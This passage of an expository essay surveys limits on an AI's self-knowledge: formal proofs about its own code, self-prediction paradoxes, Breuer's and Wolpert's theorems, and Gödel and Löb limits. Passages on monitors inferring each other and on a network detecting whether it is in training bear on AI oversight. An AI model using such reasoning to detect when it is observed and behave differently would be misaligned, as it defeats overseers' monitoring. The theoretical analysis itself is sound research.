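A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. The proofs for the 123 libraries mostly don't show that the answers are right, and they cover only the parts of each library that the entry points use. Proving that the answers are right requires a formal statement of what the right answers are, which exists for some tasks. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to the published standard for the format.

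Every proof also depends on a model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and an operating system that behaves as the model of Linux describes. If the real system behaves differently, the guarantee may fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes such a failure, in which tests of a verified implementation of zlib found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in the language Lean needs in order to run. A passage quoted in a jmason.ie (2026) entry of the same title adds that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, and that the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered.

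One way to reduce these assumptions is to prove things about the machine code rather than the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most personal computers. The proof doesn't rely on the compiler, so a compiler that secretly added instructions, as in Thompson's demonstration, could not invalidate it. It still relies on the processor working as the proof's model describes.

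AI models have begun to apply these methods to the software that runs AI agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a Claude model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus regard it as a good way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification.

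An AI could likewise prove that a neural network's program text never causes a memory error and that every pass through the network finishes. Whether the network's answers are true depends on its weights, and proving that they are true would require a formal definition of a true answer to an arbitrary question, which nobody has.

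## Predicting one's own decisions

A program that runs itself on an input determines its decision only by making it. Predicting the decision means outputting it beforehand, by a method that takes less time than making it. This is harder because the program can react to its own prediction.

### The contrarian argument

Suppose an agent must choose between 0 and 1 at noon and must announce its choice at 11:59. Four premises together rule out a correct announcement:

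1. At 11:59 the agent announces either 0 or 1.
2. The part of the agent that makes the choice reads the announcement.
3. That part picks whichever option the agent did not announce.
4. The announcement is correct only if it names the option that the agent picks.

Suppose an agent announces whether it will pick 0 or 1, and is programmed to then pick the other number. Knowing more about its own code or running on a faster computer wouldn't make its prediction correct. The argument doesn't depend on chance or free will, because a programmer can write such an agent in a few lines and its behaviour can be fully deterministic.

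The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that a calculating machine can't predict all of its own future states, even if the world obeys classical physics. In one of his arguments, which drew on Gödel, the machine has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about whether the information it then holds is consistent. This argument is weaker than the contrarian one, because a machine that refuses all such questions can easily predict its refusal.

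In 1960 the British brain researcher Donald MacKay made a related point about people. Suppose a scientist works out from a complete description of someone's brain what that person will choose. Onlookers should believe the prediction, but if the person came to believe it too, their brain would change and the description would be out of date. Predicting an eclipse is different, as MacKay pointed out in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), because anyone who accepts the theory and the data is logically bound to accept the predicted date. MacKay's argument applies to anyone whose brain changes with their beliefs, even if they aren't contrary. However, a changed brain may still make the same choice, and a forecaster may be able to allow for the change in advance.

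The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, stated the contrarian argument as a theorem about a predictor and a chooser. The chooser wants to prove the prediction wrong, knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what follows from it. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, since the chooser can calculate it.

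### Whether an agent has to defy its forecast

Scriven grants that the theorem doesn't apply to people who have no wish to falsify predictions about themselves. An AI need not have such a wish either. An agent that does whatever it announces will always predict itself correctly. Izolda Takács therefore goes too far in calling a physical agent's prediction of itself "objectively impossible".

A user could still make an obedient AI mispredict itself by telling it to predict its next word and then say a different one. This failure shows little about the AI's self-knowledge, because an engineer with a complete copy of the AI and a much faster computer would also fail if the AI read the forecast first.

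An agent that always defies its announced forecast can still know what it will do. Scriven notes that a chooser can defy one fewer predictor than it has options. With two options, defying one forecast means fulfilling the opposite one. So an agent that announces 0 can write "1" in a private log, and the entry will be correct as long as the part of the agent that chooses ignores the log. The argument rules out only a correct forecast that the choosing part takes into account.

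*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a design for a laboratory device, giving concrete form to a more general theorem by the physicist David Wolpert. The design works against any deterministic predictor that always finishes within a known time. The recursion theorem allows the device's controller to have a full description of the device. The controller runs the predictor on this description to learn which of two detectors should register a photon, then adjusts the light path so that the photon reaches the other one. The prediction fails because of self-reference, not quantum physics.

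Wani and colleagues argue that engineers can guarantee correct predictions only if they block every route by which the device's description could pass through the predictor and affect the outcome of the same run. The device may still log the description or use it to set up later runs. So hiding the announcement from the part of an AI that makes the choice is not enough if that part can run the forecasting method itself, as Scriven's chooser does.

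### The argument from running time

Even an agent that never defies its forecasts has to produce them before it decides. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd adapted a 1965 technique of the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no general method can predict every decision faster than the decider makes it.

Lloyd considers deciders that answer yes or no within a time limit, and counts silence as a no. The limit can grow with the length of the input, so that the decider has time to read it. Suppose a method F could always report any decider's answer to any problem with time to spare. A programmer could then write a decider G modeled on program D in the diagonal argument. Given a number k, G runs F to find the kth decider's answer on input k, then gives the opposite answer.

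F finishes early enough for G to answer within the limit, so G is on the list of deciders. Given its own number, G would have to return a different answer from the one it returns. So F can't exist, and any correct general method must sometimes take longer than the limit.

Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This is true of step-by-step simulation, where each simulated step takes several real ones. But the theorem is about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a copy of the program on a much faster computer could still reach the decision first.

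Like Rice's theorem, this theorem applies only to methods that must work in every case, so there may be quick methods for particular deciders. Lloyd ends with a four-question test for free will. The test treats a decider as lying if it can simulate itself and says it can predict its own decisions. That goes further than the proof, which shows only that a general method is too slow for some decisions. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an agent also can't work out in general how far ahead its predictions stay accurate, but only sketches a proof.

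### Predicting a decision by a shortcut

Lloyd gives his own lunch order as an example of a predictable decision. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos each time. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife already knew what he would order. An agent with a log of its past choices could predict its own decisions in the same way.

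A program can sometimes use a shortcut to predict its own decision exactly. Suppose a program answers yes if the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a billion is even, and it finds the sum by adding the numbers one at a time, which takes about a billion additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same sum, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in three operations, so the program can use it to predict its answer almost immediately. A proof that covers all inputs also allows exact prediction. If a program can prove that it never deletes a certain file, it can predict that it will not delete the file before it has processed any request.

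If a program acts on the result of a reliable shortcut, it can fairly be said to have decided when it uses the shortcut. If it acts only on the result of the long addition, the shortcut forecasts a decision the program has not yet made.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

If an agent knows how it would respond to each possible forecast, it can look for one that will still be true after it has read it. This is easiest with probabilities. Let p be the forecast probability that the agent will act, and let r(p) be the actual probability once it has read that forecast. The forecast is correct if

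r(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point of r.

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take the motorway, and becomes less likely to take it the more strongly it forecasts that it will:

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

A forecast of 0 makes the actual probability 0.9, and a forecast of 1 makes it 0.4, so both forecasts are wrong. A forecast of 0.6 makes it 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is correct. The agent can find this value by solving the equation, or by starting with any forecast and repeatedly replacing it with the probability it produces. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.65, 0.575, 0.6125, 0.59375 and so on, approaching 0.6. The agent needs to know r to do this, but it doesn't have to go through the decision.

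A correct forecast exists whenever r is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. Since r(0) can't be less than 0 and r(1) can't be more than 1, the graph starts on or above the diagonal line where r(p) equals p and ends on or below it. Without a jump, it must meet the line somewhere.

A contrarian agent's response does jump. Suppose its probability of acting is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Then no forecast is correct, because none matches the probability it produces. But if the agent tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 0.5, it acts with probability 0.5, and that forecast is correct. The agent then knows how likely each choice is, but not which one it will make.

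Scriven replied that a contrary chooser can falsify forecasts of this kind too. If the predictor expects a certain kind of choice x per cent of the time, the chooser can make it 100 − x per cent of the time. This works for every value of x except 50, where the chooser does what the predictor expected.

The forum post *Fixed points and free will* argues that physics seems to rule out true jumps, since even a transistor's resistance changes continuously with the voltage that controls it. If so, no physical agent could defy every possible forecast. But this argument doesn't apply to digital forecasts. A computer that writes a probability to two decimal places can give only 101 forecasts, and a program can reliably respond to 0.50 by not acting. The circuit may have a fixed point at a voltage between two valid readings, but that voltage doesn't stand for any forecast the computer can write.

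### Reflective oracles

Randomising where a contradiction would otherwise arise can make self-prediction consistent for a whole class of programs at once. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) studied programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. A program can ask the oracle whether the probability that some program M returns 1 is greater than p. M may consult the same oracle, and may be the program asking. A reflective oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

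Let M be a contrarian program that checks whether it will return 1 with probability above 0.5. It returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, so M would always return 0.
- If the probability were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, so M would always return 1.

Both cases contradict themselves, so the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle answers yes half the time.

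A program can use the oracle to estimate its own probability of returning 1 to any desired accuracy, but not to predict how a coin will land. If the program asks whether the probability is greater than p, a yes means that it is at least p, and a no means that it is at most p. Each question can therefore halve the remaining range, and ten questions can narrow it to less than a thousandth. This works for programs that are certain to finish and return 0 or 1.

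Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist in the mathematical sense, using a much more general version of the argument about the graph and the diagonal line. More than one such oracle can exist. For example, if a program returns 1 when the oracle forecasts 1 and returns 0 otherwise, its probability of returning 1 can consistently be 0, 0.5 or 1. The program fulfils whichever forecast it receives, and its code alone doesn't determine which forecast that will be.

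Agents can also use the oracle to predict each other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's source code, neither run finishes. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads with probability 0.5. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

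No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers exactly. If one could, a contrarian program could use it to calculate the odds of each of its own possible answers and then, without randomizing, give the opposite of the likelier one. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops limit-computable strategies, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, though it may never be possible to tell how close they are. Some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing.

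### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities. It revises these probabilities in rounds called days. An ordinary computer could run the algorithm, but it is far too inefficient for practical use.

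Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. An inductor must set its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm does this by simulating a market and setting each day's prices close to a fixed point, where the traders have almost nothing to gain.

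The inductor learns what its own probabilities are. For example, each day could have a statement that the inductor's probability for some claim that day is above 0.7. The inductor learns to give these statements probabilities near 1 when they are true and near 0 when they are false, provided that the claim's probability isn't too close to 0.7. Both the error and the margin around 0.7 shrink towards zero as the days pass. But Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how long this takes, and they guarantee nothing about the statement for any particular day.

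"Logical Induction" also tests the inductor with self-contradicting sentences, one for each day, that are true exactly when the inductor gives them a probability below 0.8 on that day. If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true, and traders could profit by buying. If it were clearly above 0.8, the sentence would be false, and they could profit by selling. The price therefore tends towards 0.8, and comes so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

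With 0.5 in place of 0.8, the price tends towards one half, which is also the probability in the oracle's contrarian case. But the inductor doesn't choose at random. Its price on each day is a definite number, so the sentence is either true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price afterwards to find out which.

The inductor can also partly predict the behavior of the program P, which searches for a proof in the theory T that P never halts. If the inductor learns its theorems from T, it never becomes certain that P runs forever, because T can't prove this. However, it learns to expect that P won't halt within any computable number of steps, such as 10^n steps on day n.

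The inductor trusts its later beliefs in two ways. In the long run, the probability it gives a statement now is close to the probability it expects, on average, to give it later. If it expected to become more confident on balance, it would already have raised its probability. It also treats its later confidence as evidence. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on later giving that statement a probability above 0.95, is at least 0.95, even if its unconditional probability is low. By Löb's theorem, a consistent reasoner that relies on proof alone cannot have this kind of general trust.

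Self-trust requires an exception for self-contradicting statements. Let S be the statement that the inductor will give S a probability below 0.5 next week. If next week's probability is exactly 0.5, S is false, so the inductor learns to give S a probability near 0 on that supposition. But on the supposition that next week's probability is very close to 0.5, the inductor gives S a probability of about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, therefore gives the inductor only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs in the self-trust theorem.

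## Knowing one's own present state

A program's present running state is the contents of its memory right now. Unlike its source code, this state changes as the program examines it, because the program has to store its findings in the memory it is describing.

### Counting states and records

Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 6 of them to record its own state. The 10 bits can be in 2^10 = 1,024 states, but the record can take only 2^6 = 64 values. If all 1,024 states can occur, each value of the record is compatible with 16 settings of the other 4 bits. Anyone who sees only the record can't tell which of those 16 states the machine is in.

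Whatever the code, a record can correctly describe at most one of the 16 states that contain it, so the record is complete and correct in at most 64 of the 1,024 states. Each further bit of memory outside the record doubles the number of states that share a record.

The record could also take up all 10 bits. Every state would then have its own record, but only because the memory would be a record of itself. A program that used this record, for example to count the ones in it, would have to store the count in the same memory, which would change the state.

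The counting argument doesn't apply to a self-printing program because its author has to make only one text describe itself. The designer of the 10-bit machine can do something similar by deciding that the record 000000 means "all ten bits are 0". When all ten bits are 0, the record is complete and correct. A general monitor has a harder task because it has to be right in every state the machine could be in.

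The argument assumes that all the states can occur. If a circuit continually copies five of the bits into the other five, only 32 states can occur, and a five-bit record is enough to identify each one. However, the copy takes up half of the machine's memory, which can't then be used for anything else.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that an observer inside a system can't distinguish all the present states of that system. The core of the argument is short:

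1. Whatever the observer has found out must show in the observer's own state, such as the position of a pointer or the contents of a memory.
2. At least two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer.
3. The observer is in the same state in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

The theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case, step 2 holds because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. A degree of freedom is a quantity that can vary independently, like one bit of the 10-bit machine. The theorem doesn't prevent somebody outside the system from distinguishing the states.

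*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) objects that the theorem depends on a "highly contentious requirement", since nobody would expect the state of a measuring apparatus alone to reveal everything. Even if an apparatus has enough room to describe the rest of the system, its own state can't show that the description matches. In the machine with the copying circuit, for example, if the circuit fails, the five copied bits stay as they were while the others change, and a program that reads only the copy won't detect the mismatch.

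The objection is fair, and it shows that the theorem limits self-knowledge only a little. A thermometer's reading doesn't prove that the thermometer works, but people who know how it was built can still learn the temperature from it. Similarly, a program with good reason to trust the copying circuit can rule out the 992 states in which the two halves differ and work out its state from the copy.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument that doesn't depend on how much room the observer has. Aerts calls an observer perfect for a yes-or-no property if its answer is right whatever state the observed system is in. The proof shows that an observer that is perfect for some property of itself can't also be perfect at detecting that it is perfect for that property. A second observer could check the first, but would face the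 same problem about itself. By Aerts's definition, a perfect observer must also have a state in which its answers are reversed. The contradiction arises in that state, so the proof doesn't apply to a machine that has no such state.

### Whether looking changes the state

Another possible obstacle is that measuring a thing may disturb it. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, contrasts this with the recursion theorem, which lets a program hold a complete description of itself. In classical physics, an observer can in principle make the disturbance arbitrarily small. In Svozil's example, a very light pendulum hardly affects the very heavy one it is coupled to. In quantum physics, the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum, so the disturbance has a minimum size.

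Disturbance can matter even without quantum physics. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) describes an imaginary world with deterministic, essentially classical laws, where agents are made of the same stuff as the objects they measure. An agent can directly read only its own "position" variables, not its own momentum. The paper proves that such an agent can find out another object's position or its momentum, but not both at once, so it can never learn the object's complete state.

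These results limit what a computer could learn about the exact physical state of its chips. Its digital state is far easier to read, because a circuit only has to distinguish a high voltage from a low one and can do so without changing the stored bit. Many physical states correspond to the same bits, and the program runs identically in all of them as long as the hardware works properly.

### Wolpert's inference devices

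Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives a single mathematical description of observation, prediction and memory. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the device's configuration, including the question it is set to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no.

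Let Γ be any quantity with at least two possible values. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, there must be a setup x such that, in every history where X = x,

Y = yes exactly when Γ = γ.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three possible histories:

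| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Under setup 1, the device answers the question "Is Γ equal to 1?" This setup occurs in histories a and c, and the answer is right in both. Under setup 2, which occurs only in history b, the device correctly answers "no" to the question "Is Γ equal to 2?" The device therefore infers Γ, although under setup 2 it says "no" without needing to observe anything. Wolpert acknowledges that answers that are right by accident still count under the definition.

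Even with such a generous definition, no device can infer everything. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. One question about Γ is then "Is your answer no?" To answer it, the device would need a setup in which it answers "yes" exactly when it answers "no", which is impossible.

The proof requires only that the device answers yes or no and that each answer occurs in at least one history. It does not depend on the laws of physics or the device's speed and memory, so it applies even in a small, finite, classical universe. It also applies if someone loaded the correct answer into the device beforehand. It still applies if there are many devices and an overseer that picks the right one for each question, because the group counts as one device with one final answer.

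In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this limit on predicting a universe from inside it "always seemed pretty obvious to me". He adds that spelling out all the assumptions behind such an idea is often useful.

Unlike the contrarian argument about self-prediction, the theorem doesn't require the device to defy anything, because the question alone causes the contradiction. But the proof supplies only one such question, which concerns the answer the device is giving. At 10:01 a device can correctly report that it said "no" at 10:00, because the later answer is a separate event. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity, some device infers it, and acknowledges that the limits are often irrelevant to someone who cares only about a specified set of questions. An AI checking how much memory it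 has left is in that position.

Another theorem concerns two devices, so it bears on designs where two parts of an AI monitor each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could. Then Alice could be set up to answer "Is Bob's answer yes?" while Bob was set up to answer "Is Alice's answer no?" If both were right, Alice would answer "yes" exactly when Bob did, and Bob would answer "yes" exactly when Alice answered "no", but no pair of answers meets both conditions. An earlier paper by Wolpert, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I*, also relies on a pair of computers, neither of which needs to refer to itself.

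The contradiction disappears if the monitors take turns. Alice can report at 10:00 what Bob said at 9:00, and Bob can report at 11:00 what Alice said at 10:00.

### Adding a monitor

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin asked whether a system could represent itself completely if an extra component watched the rest of it. In their model, a boundary separates each system from its surroundings, and far fewer bits can cross the boundary than the system holds. The system interprets what crosses using internal standards of comparison called quantum reference frames, much like a metre stick. A frame that reads more than a few bits takes many more bits to build than it reads.

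Fields and colleagues prove that a system can't use such a frame to determine the size or complete input-output behaviour of that frame or any of its other frames. No component can determine these for another component either. They conclude that adding monitoring levels never makes a system's self-model complete. Systems can still have self-models, but these "can only be heuristic", and in general the systems can't test them.

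A counting argument supports the claim about completeness. A 10-bit monitor can hold an exact copy of a 10-bit machine's state, but the two together have 20 bits and 1,048,576 possible states, while the monitor can hold only 1,024 different records. A second monitor that covers all 20 bits makes a 40-bit system, and each further monitor added this way also makes a system too large for that monitor to record completely.

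The rest of the argument fits a digital computer less well. The proof counts the bits that a frame has access to, but a computer can read a large memory through a narrow channel, a little at a time. At 64 bits per read, it can copy a gigabyte in about 134 million reads, provided that the gigabyte doesn't change in the meantime. The proof also requires a frame to have access to enough bits to count its own degrees of freedom, but a computer can write down the number of bits in a gigabyte using just 34 bits. Fields and colleagues could point out that the computer got this number from its designers and not by observing itself, but an AI can use what its designers tell it.

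Fields and colleagues also treat components as black boxes. They note that for classical systems their theorem follows from one by Edward Moore, which shows that no finite series of tests can determine what a black box computes. A program, however, can read another program's code. They answer this objection with Rice's theorem, which doesn't rule out a proof about a particular component.

One of their examples is a neural network that, they say, can't represent to itself whether it is in training. They argue that a signal from the training software wouldn't help, because its value would be constant within each mode. But a signal that is always 1 in training and always 0 afterwards distinguishes the two modes. Common deep-learning software has such a setting, and some layers behave differently depending on it.

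### Checkpoints and logs

A program can have a complete record of its state at an earlier moment. The operating system can make this record, called a checkpoint, by pausing the program, copying its whole memory to a disk and letting it continue. The program can then read the copy piece by piece and compare it with what its self-model implied at the time of the checkpoint. If the model implied that a bit was 1 and the checkpoint shows a 0, the model was wrong. So a computer with spare storage can test its self-model in a way that Fields and colleagues' general conclusion seems to rule out.

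The checkpoint is a complete record of one part of the system at one past moment. It doesn't describe the disk it is stored on, and it becomes more out of date as the program reads it.

Logs can extend this to every moment since the checkpoint. If a program is deterministic apart from its inputs, the operating system only has to record each input and exactly when it arrived. Rerunning the program from the checkpoint with the same inputs recreates each later state. For a program that receives 1,000 bytes a second, the log grows by about 86 megabytes a day, even if the program uses many gigabytes of memory. This is consistent with the counting argument, because the log only has to distinguish between the states that can follow from one known starting point. Recreating a state takes time, and the second run needs its own memory.

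### Examining a system while it runs

Pausing matters because a program that scans its memory while running can produce a record of a state it was never in. Suppose a program reads ten memory cells in order, and the number 7 is in cell 9. After the scan has passed cell 2, another part of the program moves the 7 from cell 9 to cell 2. The scan then reaches cell 9, which is now empty. The finished record contains no 7, although a 7 was in memory the whole time.

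An engineer can avoid this problem by pausing a program before examining it and keeping any notes outside its memory. A second copy of an AI, running on another computer, could examine the paused original in the same way. Some operating systems also let a program split in two, so that one copy can study the memory as it was at the moment of the split while the other continues working. In each case, the examiner can have a complete record of the digital state of what it examines, but not of its own state during the examination.

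### Williamson's argument from gradual change

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. He argues that almost no conditions are luminous. Feeling cold seems like a good candidate for one.

Williamson imagines someone who feels cold at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and suppose that the person considers throughout whether they feel cold. The argument has two premises:

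1. If the person feels cold at one moment, they know at that moment that they feel cold.
2. If they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later.

The person feels cold at dawn. By premise 1 they know it, so by premise 2 they still feel cold a millisecond later. If dawn is at six o'clock, 21.6 million such steps lead to the false conclusion that they feel cold at noon. Williamson rejects premise 1, and so denies that feeling cold is luminous.

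His defence of premise 2 is that people can't discriminate perfectly between their own feelings. Someone who has only just stopped feeling cold is almost as confident of feeling cold as they were a millisecond earlier. If that confidence is now misplaced, the earlier confidence was too unreliable to count as knowledge. The argument works for any condition that a person can leave gradually in this way, but not for one that always holds.

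Premise 2 can fail for a digital machine. Suppose a memory cell holds a whole number that rises by 1 at each step, and the condition is that the number is below 50. A program that compares the number with 50 answers "yes" at 49 and "no" at 50. The answer changes exactly when the condition does, so the program is fully reliable at 49 even though the condition is false one step later.

The comparison takes time, so the number may reach 50 before the program answers. The program can avoid this by keeping the number fixed until it has answered.

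The argument is stronger when applied to what a neural network can detect about itself through its learned connections. Suppose an internal value can change in steps of 0.001, but later layers respond reliably only to differences of at least 0.02. If the condition is that the value is above 0.5, those layers respond almost identically at 0.501 and 0.499. At 0.501 the condition holds, but the network can't reliably detect it. An ordinary program could detect it by reading the stored value, so the limit comes from how the network reads the value, not from self-knowledge in general. Some conditions, such as being uncertain, also have no exact threshold for a program to check.

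### Records that are good enough

An AI rarely needs a complete record of its state. Six bits can't identify all 1,024 states of a machine, but they can hold the answers to any six yes-or-no questions about the rest of its memory. For example, one bit can record whether the number of ones in a block of memory is odd or even. If a fault later flips a bit in the block, the count will no longer match the record, and the machine can detect the fault without a copy of the block.

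Some records also never go out of date. For the eight-bit machine described earlier, one bit recording that its number started out odd is always enough to show that it will never halt.

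## Proving that one's own reasoning is sound

The proof that the eight-bit machine never halts is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. An AI that relies on proofs about its own code would therefore benefit from a proof that its reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. Consistency, the absence of contradictions, is a weaker requirement, but most useful theories can't prove even their own consistency.

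### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let T be a formal theory, and let Con(T) be the statement that no proof in T ends in 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T does not prove Con(T), provided that:

1. A computer can check T's proofs.
2. T contains enough arithmetic to follow any finite computation and to prove basic general facts about its own proofs, as Peano arithmetic does.
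3. T is consistent.

The program P searches T for a proof that P never halts, and halts if it finds one. A consistent T can't prove that P never halts, but it can prove that if T is consistent, P never halts. It therefore can't prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, because the two together would prove that P never halts.

Con(T) has to be a statement of arithmetic, so someone must first define "proof in T" in terms of numbers. In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, the Cambridge computer scientist Paulson (2021) compares these definitions to a computer program that fills many pages. He used the proof assistant Isabelle to produce the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

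A careless definition can make the theorem trivial. In *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, Coquand (2026) had Claude write a proof for the proof assistant Agda. An early version used a function meant to list a theory's theorems. The specification required the list to include every theorem but didn't exclude non-theorems. Claude could therefore use a faulty list and get a very short proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but was unrelated to it. The corrected proof is about 50,000 lines long.

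A different definition of proof only appears to get around the theorem. Call a proof "safe" if it doesn't end in 0 = 1. If T is consistent, all of its proofs are safe, and T can easily prove that no safe proof ends in 0 = 1, since this is true by definition. But T can't prove that combining two safe proofs always gives another safe proof, so it hasn't ruled out a contradiction.

### Löb's theorem

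In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general theorem. Write □A for the statement, in T's own language, that A has a proof in T. For a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the following hold for all statements A and B:

- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can follow the check of the proof step by step.
- D2: T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of B.
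- D3: T proves that if □A, then □□A. This is D1 carried out inside T.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof uses a statement L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → A).

In words, L is equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then A". A statement can refer to itself for the same reason that a program can obtain its own text. Now suppose that T proves □A → A.

1. By the choice of L, T proves L → (□L → A).
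2. By D1, T proves □(L → (□L → A)).
3. Using D2 twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □A).
4. By D3, T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 3, this gives □L → □A.
5. T proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □L → A.
6. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By D1, T proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the statement 0 = 1. Con(T) is the negation of □A in this case. If T proves Con(T), it also proves □A → A, because an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove Con(T).

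### What a reasoner can't certify

Suppose an AI accepts a statement only after proving it in a formal system T. Certifying this method would mean proving □A → A in T for every statement A, where □A → A says that if T proves A, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if it also proves A.

For example, let A be the statement that the AI's code never deletes a certain file. Suppose the AI hasn't found a proof of A, but tries to prove in T that any proof of A it finds there will be correct. If T could prove this, T could also prove A. So if the code does delete the file, a sound T can't prove this, even though it will never prove A. An agent deciding whether to approve a successor that reasons in T has the same problem.

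The AI can still prove A by analysing the code, and then act on the result. It lacks only a guarantee, proved in T, that covers all its proofs.

T can also prove limited guarantees. If no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1, T can prove this by going through every possible string up to that length. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that much shorter proofs exist, with a length that grows only as a fixed power of n. A machine with finite storage can hold proofs only up to some length, so one such guarantee could cover all of them, but the proof of the guarantee might be too long for the machine to hold.

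### Why a proof of one's own consistency would be weak evidence

Even if Gödel's theorem were false and T did prove Con(T), the proof would do little to reassure anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. Such a theory proves every statement. If it proves both B and not-B, then for any C, "B or C" follows from B, and C follows from "B or C" and not-B.

Gödel's theorem implies that a theory that meets the first two conditions is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

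A consistent theory can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. Suppose that T is consistent, and add the axiom that T is inconsistent. The new theory is still consistent, because otherwise T would prove its own consistency. But the new theory proves that T is inconsistent, and since it includes all of T, it also proves that it is inconsistent itself.

Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers and they have found no contradiction in more than a century of use. They can also prove it consistent using set theory, but anyone who relies on that proof has to trust set theory.

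### Harrison's two proofs

Proof assistants are a good test of these limits because they are real programs that follow exact rules of reasoning. In many of them, a small part of the program called the kernel does the final check of every step. The kernel of HOL Light is about 400 lines long. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects.

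In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to examine a detailed model of its own kernel. He wanted to rule out errors in the logic and the code, and earlier versions of HOL had contained both. One error in the code was a failure to rename variables. For example, for every number x, there is some number y that differs from x. If a program replaces x with y without first renaming the original y, it produces the false statement that some number y differs from itself.

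Because of Gödel's theorem, Harrison could not expect HOL Light to prove its full logic consistent, so he proved two similar results:

- HOL Light proves that its logic is consistent without the axiom of infinity.
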